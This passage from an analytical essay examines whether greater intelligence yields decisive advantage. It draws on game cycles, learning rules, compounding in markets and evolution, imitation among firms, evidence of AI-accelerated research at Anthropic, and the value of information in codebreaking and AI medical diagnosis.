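The ceiling does not help a human who plays an engine, because it limits how far the strongest players can pull ahead of one another, and humans are well below it. As Gwern notes, even grandmasters constantly make mistakes, and an engine can exploit mistakes that no human opponent would notice. The range below the ceiling is also very wide. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020) puts a novice's rating at about 1,000 and the world champion's above 2,800. With that gap, the novice would expect to score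 one point in about 32,000 games.

The intractability argument depends less on how hard a game is to compute than on how far humans are from playing it perfectly. Chess on an ordinary board is much too large to search exhaustively, yet its best players may be close to perfect play. A skeptic who could show that humans are already close to the best possible performance in a field such as negotiation or military planning would have good reason to expect AI to gain little there. That evidence cannot come from complexity theory, because hard problems usually leave more room for improvement than easy ones.

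### Can the right style beat a stronger player?

Elo treats a player's strength as a single number, so a player who beats B should also beat everyone B beats. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule, because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper. If important contests worked that way, a less intelligent player might only need to find the right counter to beat a more intelligent one.

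In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) investigated how common such cycles are at different levels of skill. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 players from search programs that looked different distances ahead, including some that tried to lose, and calculated which players beat which. To measure cycles, they found the mixture of players that no other player in the collection could exploit, removed the players in that mixture, and repeated the process on the rest. If the group removed at some level is large, many players at that level counter one another.

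The groups were small among the worst players, largest in the middle and small again at the top, which gives the spinning-top shape. All nine real games tested fitted this pattern, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and the video game StarCraft II. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 recorded games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. A middling player can often beat a slightly stronger opponent by choosing a style that opponent finds awkward. At the top, fewer styles work, and results depend more on skill.

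The cycles in the middle can be very long. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In their proof, each strategy uses its first stones to encode an identity number. It then decodes its opponent's number and resigns if it is supposed to lose to that opponent, or plays on if it is supposed to win. No human would play like this, but the proof shows that cycles aren't limited to simple games.

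Skill counts for less in some contests than in chess. One is Colonel Blotto, a game that theorists use to study conflict. Two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. Any fixed division loses to some other division. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the groups of strategies that beat one another in cycles keep growing as play improves, so the strongest players have to mix ever more strategies unpredictably. Czarnecki and colleagues also suggest that people choose to play games in which practice helps, which would make popular games a biased sample of contests in general.

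A highly rated player can also have a weakness that weaker players can sometimes exploit. Human players found ways to beat OpenAI Five, a program that had defeated professionals at the video game Dota 2. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by slowly encircling its stones. Another program, not a human, had discovered this weakness by playing more than a million games against the same type of opponent. The spinning top describes how strategies compare when all of them are available, so a program that wins almost all its ordinary games may still be lower on it than its record suggests.

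### When a weaker player is safe

In some games, a simple learning rule protects a player from any opponent, however intelligent. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) studies repeated two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. Every such game has a value, which is the smallest average loss a player can guarantee by choosing randomly among strategies in the right proportions. If we count a loss as 1, a tie as ½ and a win as 0, the value of rock-paper-scissors is ½.

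Under the rule, each of the player's n strategies has a weight that starts at 1. In each round the player picks a strategy at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The player then works out what every strategy would have lost in that round and multiplies its weight by b^loss, where b is slightly below 1. The player gradually stops using strategies that would have done badly.

For 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the recommended b is about 0.955. If the opponent plays rock 20 times in a row, paper would have lost nothing, so its weight stays at 1, while rock's falls to 0.63 and scissors' to 0.40. The player then chooses paper 49% of the time, rock 31% and scissors 20%. The shift is slow enough that an opponent who notices it and switches to scissors gains little.

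Freund and Schapire proved that after T rounds the player's average expected loss exceeds the value of the game by no more than

√(2 ln n / T) + ln n / T

With three strategies and 1,000 rounds, this comes to about 0.048. Even an opponent who knows the rule and the current weights can therefore inflict an average loss of at most 0.548, compared with 0.5 between equals. After 10,000 rounds, the limit is 0.515. A player who already understands rock-paper-scissors can do better by picking each option a third of the time, but the rule also works for a player who starts with no knowledge of the payoffs. The later journal article, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), also gives bounds that hold against any opponent and proves that a variant of the method is optimal in a strong sense.

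The skeptics are right that a gap in intelligence can give almost no advantage. If a contest has a few options and repeats often, and the players learn after each round how each option would have done, the weaker side can keep the result close to even without outthinking its opponent or even understanding what the opponent is doing.

Freund and Schapire point out that a game may be too large for the standard way of calculating an optimal mixture. Their own learning rule has the same problem. A strategy for a board game is a complete plan that fixes a reply to every position the player might face. Czarnecki and colleagues count more than 10^567 plans that behave differently even in tic-tac-toe. The bound on the rule's average loss depends only on the logarithm of that number, so about 1.1 million games would be enough to bring the loss within 0.05 of the game's value. But the rule needs a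 separate weight for every plan, and there are far more plans than atoms in the observable universe. Tic-tac-toe players can avoid losing without the rule because the game is easy to analyse.

This does not work for chess, which has more than 10^40 possible positions. Even if a plan had to choose between just two moves in only 10^18 of them, there would be 2^(10^18) plans, and the bound would come within 0.05 of the game's value only after more than 10^20 games. The player would also need to know how every other plan would have fared in each game, but can't tell from a finished game how the opponent would have answered moves that nobody played.

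A human could shrink the problem by applying the rule to a short list, such as ten openings. After 1,000 games, the human's average loss would be at most 0.07 above that of the best opening on the list. But that loss depends on how well the same human plays after the opening, and against Stockfish the human would lose nearly every game with any of the ten.

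## Do small advantages compound in markets, evolution and repeated competition?

Premise 5 of the intractability argument is that slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences. Gwern objects that this ignores compound interest, through which a small advantage can grow into a crushing one. Gwern also notes that intelligence has little to do with any particular day-to-day decision but correlates strongly with how people's lives turn out, because its small benefits add up while random noise cancels out. This second effect is averaging, which over many independent tries reveals an existing edge but doesn't enlarge it as compounding does, where each gain helps to produce the next.

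### How averaging differs from compounding

If one trader makes $101 a day and another makes $100, and both keep the money in a safe, the first will always have made 1% more. If their daily profits fluctuate, the better trader is more likely to be ahead the longer they trade, as in a long match, but the expected lead stays at 1%. The lead grows if they instead start with equal capital and reinvest everything, and the ratio of the first trader's capital to the second's rises by 1% each round. The first trader then has 2.7 times as much as the second after 100 rounds, 145 times as much after 500 and about 21,000 times as much after 1,000.

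A small edge therefore needs many rounds to compound into a large one. Gwern gives the example of a shipping company that saves 1–2% through better planning, in an industry where profits are only a few per cent of revenue. With revenue of $100 million and costs of $97 million, cutting costs by 1% raises profit from $3 million to almost $4 million. This large gain from a small improvement counts against premise 4. But suppose the company and a rival of the same size that hasn't cut its costs both reinvest all their profits, and each extra dollar of revenue takes a dollar of investment. After 30 years the company will be only about 32% larger than its rival.

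Averaging over many decisions can also reduce the effect of luck less than the arithmetic suggests. If intelligence had a correlation of 0.1 with the outcome of each decision and everything else were independent noise, its correlation with the total over 100 decisions would be about 0.71. Tarmo Strenze's 2007 review of studies that followed people over time found that intelligence had a correlation above 0.5 with education but only about 0.2 with income. Luck often doesn't cancel out in real life, because an illness or a rich family affects thousands of later decisions at once.

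### Skill and the number of bets

Investment managers have a formula for averaging, which Richard Grinold proposed in 1989. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, gives it as

IR = IC × √BR

The information ratio (IR) is a fund's average return above a benchmark, such as a stock index, divided by how much that excess return typically fluctuates. The information coefficient (IC) measures skill as the correlation between the manager's forecasts and actual results. Breadth (BR) is the number of independent bets.

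If every bet won or lost the same amount, a correlation of 0.02 would mean being right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. A manager with that skill who makes 100 bets a year has a ratio of 0.02 × √100 = 0.2, and will do worse than the benchmark in about 42% of years. With 10,000 bets, the ratio rises to 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, and that falls to about 2% of years. Both percentages assume that returns follow a bell curve. As with games, a manager with half the skill needs four times as many bets to reach the same ratio.

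The formula is easy to misuse because bets are rarely independent. Menchero warns that many practitioners count every stock in a portfolio as a separate bet, which makes them too optimistic. If a manager's forecasts tend to go wrong together, more bets eventually stop helping. Zhuanxin Ding and Doug Martin's version of the rule allows for this by letting skill vary from period to period. If skill averages 0.02 and typically varies by 0.02, then 10,000 stocks give a ratio of about 0.9 instead of 2, and no number of stocks can raise it above 1. Thousands of copies of one AI model are likely to make the same mistakes, so they may be making far fewer independent bets than decisions.

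Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund is the most famous fund based on many small bets. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that, before fees, it returned an average of 66% a year from 1988 to 2018 and had no losing years. The figures became public in a 2019 book by Gregory Zuckerman. Robert Mercer, who later helped run the firm, reportedly said that it was right on 50.75% of its trades. If wins and losses were equal in size, that would imply a skill of 0.015, and 100,000 independent trades a year would give an information ratio of about 4.7.

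A ratio that high makes it safe to borrow. If a strategy earns 5% a year and typically varies by about 1%, a fund that borrows to make its bets eight times larger earns about 40%, minus interest, and still rarely has a bad year. 7 Circles' *Renaissance* quotes Zuckerman saying people overlook the importance of "ample and cheap leverage", which Medallion can get because its returns are so consistent.

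Medallion is also an extreme case chosen from thousands of funds, so luck alone could explain its long run of profitable years. A fund with a 75% chance of a profit each year would go 31 years without a loss about once in 7,500 attempts. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the size of Medallion's profits. Those profits also don't seem to have depended on one exceptional person. Duprey (2026), in *The Greatest Fund Ever?*, reports that annual returns before fees rose from 62% to 75–80% after Simons stepped back in 2010.

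### Why the profits stop compounding

Duprey puts Medallion's return after fees at about 40% a year. At that rate, $100 million invested in 1988 would have grown to about $3.4 trillion by the end of 2018. Medallion held roughly $10 billion, because Renaissance limited its size and paid out the profits. A trader who buys a lot of an underpriced stock pushes its price up, which removes the opportunity. Averaging worked very well for Medallion, but its strategies could use only a limited amount of money, and this soon limited compounding. Renaissance also runs larger funds for outside investors, and 7 Circles quotes a description of their results as "nothing out of the ordinary."

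*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) models this limit. Each manager can beat the benchmark on the first dollar invested, but trading costs rise faster than the size of the fund. Investors respond to good results by adding money until the fund is so large that they can expect no further excess return. Someone who looked only at those returns would wrongly conclude that the managers have no skill.

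If a manager with skill α actively invests q dollars and trading costs are aq², the gain before fees is αq − aq². The gain is greatest when q = α/2a, where it equals α²/4a, and the manager collects all of it in fees. A manager with twice the skill therefore earns four times as much. The model contradicts premise 4, since reward rises faster than skill, but it gives some support to premise 5, because a manager whose skill stays the same eventually stops growing.

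Berk and Green fitted the model to American mutual funds and estimated that about 80% of managers had enough skill to beat their own fees on at least the first dollar they managed. That figure depends heavily on the model. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model treats departures from a fund's best size incorrectly, and proposes an alternative.

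Competitors can also learn the strategy. McLean and Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* studied 97 company characteristics that academics had used to predict stock returns. For each one, it calculated the profit from buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest.

| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
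| The original study's sample | 0.582% |
| After the sample but before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

McLean and Pontiff estimated that, after allowing for differences between the predictors, returns were 26% lower after the sample ended and 58% lower after publication. The 26% decline is an upper limit on how much of the original result came from searching the data until a pattern appeared. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. Returns fell most for strategies that had looked most profitable and for those that were cheap to carry out.

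More than 40% of the original return remained after publication, so copying did not remove the advantage entirely. But an investor who hoped to compound 7.2% a year would have earned only about 3.2%. An AI that discovered such a pattern would also lose much of its lead once others noticed it, as with a published reformulation.

### A 1% advantage in evolution

Compounding can go much further when the winners are copies of one another and losers can't imitate them. In 1927 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the chance that a new beneficial mutation survives. Suppose each carrier leaves 1.01 surviving offspring on average, while everyone else leaves 1. The actual number varies at random, and the first carrier has about a 36% chance of leaving none, compared with 37% for anyone else. Let p be the chance that a carrier's line of descendants survives indefinitely. It dies out only if the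 lines of all the carrier's offspring do. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random counts, this gives

1 − p = e^(−1.01p)

The solution is p ≈ 0.02, about twice the advantage. So a mutation that is better than everything else in the population disappears about 98% of the time.

The advantage is most likely to be lost while carriers are rare. With 100 carriers, the chance that every line dies out is 14%, and with 230 it is 1%. After that, growth is nearly certain for as long as the advantage lasts. In the simplest case, a 1% advantage multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1.01 each generation. To go from 1% of the population to 99%, that ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase that takes about 920 generations. With a 10% advantage, it takes about 96.

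Haldane's result implies that a single agent that is 1% better than its rivals will probably fail through bad luck before its advantage can compound. But if a mutation with the same advantage appears 35 times, there is an even chance that at least one line survives, and with 150 appearances the chance rises to 95%. Software can avoid most of this early risk because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model on its first day.

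An advantage too small to notice in any one contest can still decide nearly everything over many rounds, as the 920 generations show. How long this takes depends on the length of each round. Bacteria that divide every half hour could complete 920 generations in about 19 days, whereas humans would need around 23,000 years. The advantage also has to last, and over 23,000 years the environment may change enough to turn it into a handicap.

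Advantages can keep accumulating even when each new one is smaller than the last. Since 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory has been growing twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. After 50,000 generations, they grew about 70% faster than their ancestor and easily outcompeted it. More than half of the gain in growth rate came in the first 10,000 generations, but Lenski's group found that the data fit a curve with no upper limit better than one that levels off.

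### When early luck compounds

A process that compounds advantages gained through skill can also compound those gained through luck. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), using a model in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

Suppose two technologies compete for buyers who arrive one at a time. Each buyer prefers one of them by 10 points, but also gains one point for every existing user of the technology they choose. At first, buyers follow their own taste. Once either technology is 11 users ahead, every later buyer chooses it, even those who would otherwise prefer its rival. If tastes are evenly split, this happens after about 121 purchases on average, and each technology is equally likely to win.

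If 51% of buyers prefer technology A, it takes the market 61% of the time. If buyers didn't benefit from other people using the same technology, A would get 51% of sales. That benefit therefore raises A's expected share, but it also creates a 39% chance that the less popular technology takes over. If 55% of buyers prefer A, it wins 90% of the time.

The result also depends on how long buyers choose independently before the market tips, because compounding rewards skill reliably only if there have been enough independent choices for luck to average out. If the lead needed were 101 users instead of 11, A would win about 98% of the time with the same 51% support.

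Economists disagree about how often inferior technologies win. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived because typists had already learned it. In 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was weak, and that some of it came from tests in which Dvorak himself was involved. They also pointed out that the owner of a much better technology can profit by helping people switch to it.

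Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts avoided this problem by running the same market several times. In their Music Lab experiment (2006), about 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others joined one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with no downloads, so any differences between them came from chance.

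The researchers measured quality by the choices of visitors who saw no download counts. When visitors could see the counts, the most popular songs gained a larger share of downloads, and which songs became popular was harder to predict. Both effects grew when the site listed songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. Watts later wrote that a song among the five best had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five.

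In a second experiment, in 2008, Salganik and Watts showed visitors false counts that reversed the songs' true order of popularity. Many of the wrongly promoted songs stayed popular, although the very best songs gradually recovered. This suggests that an advantage in quality can overcome bad luck if it is large, but may not if it is small. The experiment casts doubt on premise 5 because tiny early differences had large effects, but it doesn't show that a slightly more intelligent competitor would usually benefit from them.

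### How long firms stay ahead

A firm's rivals, unlike a bacterium's, can usually copy it. Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies in the early 1980s and found that competitors typically had detailed information about a new product within about a year. But an earlier study of 48 products by Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner found that imitators still spent about 65% as much money as the innovator and took about 70% as long. Competitors imitated around 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

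Imitation has also become faster. Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort studied 46 major new products and found that the average time before a competitor entered the market fell from about 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Robert Wiggins and Timothy Ruefli found that only about 5% of 6,772 firms stayed much more profitable than the rest of their industry for ten years or more.

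How long an advantage lasts matters because growth compounds. A firm that grows 20% a year faster than an equal rival will be about twice the rival's size after four years and 38 times its size after 20. If the rival copies the firm's methods after four years, the firm may stay twice as large, but its relative lead stops growing. Imitation therefore usually prevents a single innovation from producing a crushing advantage. A firm that could innovate every few years, faster than others could copy its last innovation, would not face the same limit.

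Leads among AI companies have been brief. In Epoch AI's record of the best "non-reasoning" models, which answer without first working through a problem at length, the lead passed between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google five times from May 2024 to February 2025. No company led for more than about four months.

Revenue can compound even while the technical lead passes from one company to another. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes how revenue pays for more computing power, which supports further growth. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the industry's growth rate moved toward Anthropic's, just as a population comes to resemble its fastest-growing members. But companies' growth rates change more quickly than genes do. Fortune reported in November 2026 that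 Anthropic's revenue had grown about 47% in the third quarter, which would come to less than fivefold over a year.

### Is AI research compounding?

AI systems that help build better AI systems could produce new advantages faster than earlier ones fade. The best evidence that this may be happening is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

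Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up, which relies partly on an internal index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

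METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR is less sure of this than of the acceleration itself, but it ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

If AI did double the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better models come from better methods and more training computation. Since computation did not grow faster, methods must have improved roughly two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square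 root of work, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much work.

Cotra then raises this to about ten times, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Earlier, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to infer, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagreed. The estimates are compatible, but they leave a wide range of possibilities.

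AI research can double its pace without compounding. If it runs at twice its previous speed for five years, it will produce ten years' worth of progress. If it starts at double speed and then doubles again each year, five years will produce 62 years' worth. A year of data cannot reliably distinguish these cases. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic's own reports had suggested a one-time jump from a single exceptional model, Mythos Preview. But Cotra's reasoning implies that even a constant doubled pace requires more and more help from AI, since each new method is harder to find than the last. A doubled pace that held for several years without faster growth in computation would therefore be evidence of compounding.

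The feedback could weaken if something other than researchers' time becomes the bottleneck. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that engineers who write code several times faster still have to wait for computing clusters, electricity and clean data to test their ideas. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR looked for such limits and found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR had far better information than an outside critic, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check it.

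Anthropic also redacted most of the other evidence that METR found most informative. Scores on the benchmarks behind the public figures are nearing their maximum, and the tasks mostly have clear answers. METR is uncertain how closely progress on them reflects ability in messier work. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic said on November 10 that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

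It is also unclear whether the acceleration gives Anthropic a growing lead over its competitors. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Anthropic said it redacted information that could accelerate other developers, so it evidently expects them to be able to copy what it has learned. If they do, AI companies may stay close to one another while all pulling further ahead of people who work without AI.

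## Does advantage come from information more than computation?

In chess both players see the whole board, so the stronger player wins by thinking better. In most other contests the two sides know different things, and the side that learns a crucial fact can win without solving a hard problem. Premise 1 of the intractability argument treats computation as the bottleneck. If the bottleneck is information, complexity theory has little bearing on who wins, but extra intelligence may also achieve little without access to the facts.

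### What a fact is worth

The value of information is how much a decision-maker can expect to gain by learning a fact before deciding. Ronald Howard, an engineer who helped to found decision analysis, set out the theory in 1966. If a is an action, U is its payoff and x is the fact, then

value of information = E[max_a E(U | a, x)] − max_a E(U | a)

The first term is the average payoff of an agent who learns x and then picks the best action. The second is the best average payoff an agent can get by choosing without knowing x.

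Suppose a shipping company can send a cargo through a strait or by a longer route. The strait earns $100,000 if it is open and loses $60,000 if a storm has closed it, while the longer route always earns $40,000. If the strait has a 70% chance of being open, it earns $52,000 on average, so the company chooses it. If the company could learn whether the strait was open before choosing, it would use the strait 70% of the time and the longer route 30% of the time, averaging $82,000. That information is therefore worth $30,000.

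A forecast is worth less because it can be wrong. The table assumes that the forecast is equally accurate whether the strait is open or closed.

| How often the forecast is right | Average profit | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $82,000 | $30,000 |
| 80% | $67,600 | $15,600 |
| 60% | $53,200 | $1,200 |
| 55% | $52,000 | $0 |

The 55% forecast is worth nothing because the company would choose the strait whatever the forecast was. A faster computer is also worth nothing, because the sums take a minute and more calculation can't make a 70% chance pay more than $52,000. A better forecaster might work out from old weather records that a storm is likely, but only if the records contain some sign of it.

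### Bits and speed

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In a blind search, where every candidate is equally likely, each bit halves the number left to check. A 20-bit clue divides the search by 2^20, or about a million, which saves as much time as using a machine a million times faster. The 36-year brute-force search through 60 variables would take about 18 minutes if someone supplied the correct values of 20 of them.

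Gaining information can take far fewer resources than gaining speed. An agent can get 20 bits from 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, but it must double its hardware each time it doubles its speed.

When the search has some structure, one bit may be far more useful than another. Knowing the values of a formula's backdoor variables makes the rest of the formula easy to solve, while knowing the values of the same number of other variables may help very little. The number of bits also doesn't determine how useful a fact is to a decision-maker, who may learn a great deal that doesn't affect the choice.

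Computation can replace new information only if the agent could work out the answer from what it already has. A logical formula determines its own solutions, so a fast enough machine can find them without further information. But if someone tosses a coin in another room, no machine can calculate how it landed, even though the answer is only one bit. Someone has to look or install a sensor. Gwern gives the example of a self-driving car that has worse vision than a human driver but can be fitted with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so the car doesn't have to infer them from an image.

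### Keys and codes

Attackers rarely break the mathematics of encryption, as Gwern told lazygraduatestudent, because a stolen key lets them skip a search too long for any computer. But this also means that intelligence doesn't always decide who succeeds. A clerk with the right access can hand over a key that the cleverest outsider could never compute. Intelligence mainly helps an outsider find a way into the system.

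The Battle of Midway shows how much a small piece of information can change. By spring 1942, US Navy codebreakers in Hawaii, led by Joseph Rochefort, could read parts of messages in Japan's main naval code. They knew that Japan was planning a large attack on a place it called AF. Rochefort believed that AF was Midway, an American-held atoll, but some officers in Washington suspected other targets. Rochefort's colleague Jasper Holmes suggested a test. The Navy used an undersea cable, which Japan could not intercept, to tell the Midway garrison to report over unencrypted radio that its fresh-water plant had broken down. Soon the codebreakers read a Japanese message that AF was short of water.

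The test answered one yes-or-no question, so it could supply at most one bit of information on average, but it was valuable because of the decision that depended on it. Admiral Chester Nimitz had three aircraft carriers available against four in the main Japanese force. Because he knew the target and the approximate date, he had repair crews patch up the damaged *Yorktown* in about three days and sent all three carriers to wait northeast of Midway. Japanese planners expected them to leave Hawaii only after the attack had begun. On June 4, American dive bombers fatally damaged all four Japanese carriers, and the United States lost one of its own, the *Yorktown*.

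The information changed where the American carriers were when the battle started. It gave Nimitz no extra ships and did not guarantee a victory. American torpedo bombers attacked first and took terrible losses without hitting a carrier, and one group of dive bombers found the Japanese fleet by following a lone destroyer. Getting the information also took intelligence, since skilled analysts had spent months breaking into the code and then thought of a simple way to settle the remaining doubt.

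### Choosing which tests to order

Medical diagnosis gives a more direct comparison of how well AI and humans seek information, because a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. On October 22, 2026, the journal *Science* published a Microsoft study that compared an AI system called MAI-DxO with general physicians on simulated cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

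*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the design in an earlier version of the study. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the file doesn't include a test, the gatekeeper invents a realistic result that fits the case, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model grades the final diagnosis, and the researchers add up what the visits and tests would have cost.

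MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a list of the most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. In effect, the panel estimates whether a test's information is worth its price before ordering it.

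The 2025 version used OpenAI's o3 model, and its physicians worked without reference materials.

| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best evidence about choosing information comes from comparing o3 alone with MAI-DxO on a budget. Both use the same model, so greater medical knowledge cannot explain how MAI-DxO reached similar accuracy for less than a third of the cost. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. o3 alone treated a reaction to antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in a hospital and asked the patient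 about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it and a test confirmed it, for a total of $795.

The gap between AI and physicians is harder to interpret. The budget version outperformed the physicians while spending less, so its advantage may have come from choosing better tests, making better use of the results, or both. o3 alone also scored high despite its wasteful choices, which suggests that broad medical knowledge accounts for much of the gap. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, similarly reports that much of the improvement in the published study came from stronger underlying models. Knowledge and choice are also hard to separate, since a doctor who has never heard of a disease won't order the test for it. Nori and colleagues found that weaker models saved money because they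 considered too few diagnoses and never ordered the tests that would have confirmed the right one.

The comparison also favoured the AI in some respects. Hospitals usually refer cases this hard to specialists or teams, but the study tested only individual generalists. Every patient in the hard cases was ill, so the study could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

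Other research suggests that AI does less well at the start of a case. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. General-purpose models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses, which an agent needs to judge which test would be most useful. These low scores don't show that physicians would do better. allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* reports that in a different study, published in *Science*, the AI scored 67% at emergency triage, when little information is available, against 50–55% for two attending physicians. However, it criticises that study for rewarding long lists of tests with no penalty for unnecessary ones.

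### Facts that thinking cannot supply

The Microsoft cases all had answers that some doctor had already found, but skeptics are more concerned with facts that nobody knows yet. Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that additional reasoning has diminishing returns because the supply of reliable information is limited. Language models have now absorbed most of the knowledge that billions of people built up over millennia by observing and testing the world, and Heylighen expects further training on it to add less and less. New knowledge requires interaction with the world through experiments, instruments and fieldwork, which Heylighen thinks no AI could carry out independently, however much computing power it had.

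In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan says that humans are limited by computing power in chess and by knowledge in medical research, while writing has intrinsic limits. AI's success at chess is therefore a poor guide to medical research or writing, and Narayanan argues that most tasks are not like chess. Narayanan adds that AI can no longer learn much from the internet and now has to "learn by doing", so its progress depends on how quickly people adopt it. Self-driving cars, for example, took decades.

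Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects far more from AI but accepts much of this. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* asks how much an extra unit of intelligence adds when other things stay the same, and names five factors that limit the return:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace;
- the need for data, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them;
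- intrinsic complexity, which makes some systems unpredictable even with good data;
- constraints from people, such as laws, clinical trials and habits;
- the laws of physics.

Amodei still predicted that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, a roughly tenfold acceleration. Suppose a research project takes ten years, with six years of thinking and four of waiting for experiments. If the thinking took no time, the project would still take four years, which is only 2.5 times faster. A tenfold acceleration would also require cutting the four years of experiments to one.

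### Getting more from each experiment

A better reasoner can cut that waiting time by needing fewer experiments. Suppose one of 1,024 samples is contaminated, and a laboratory can mix material from many samples and test the mixture. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. Testing half of them together, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on, always takes ten. No reasoner can guarantee success with fewer than ten unless it already has some information about which samples are suspect, because identifying one sample out of 1,024 takes ten bits and a yes-or-no test supplies at most one.

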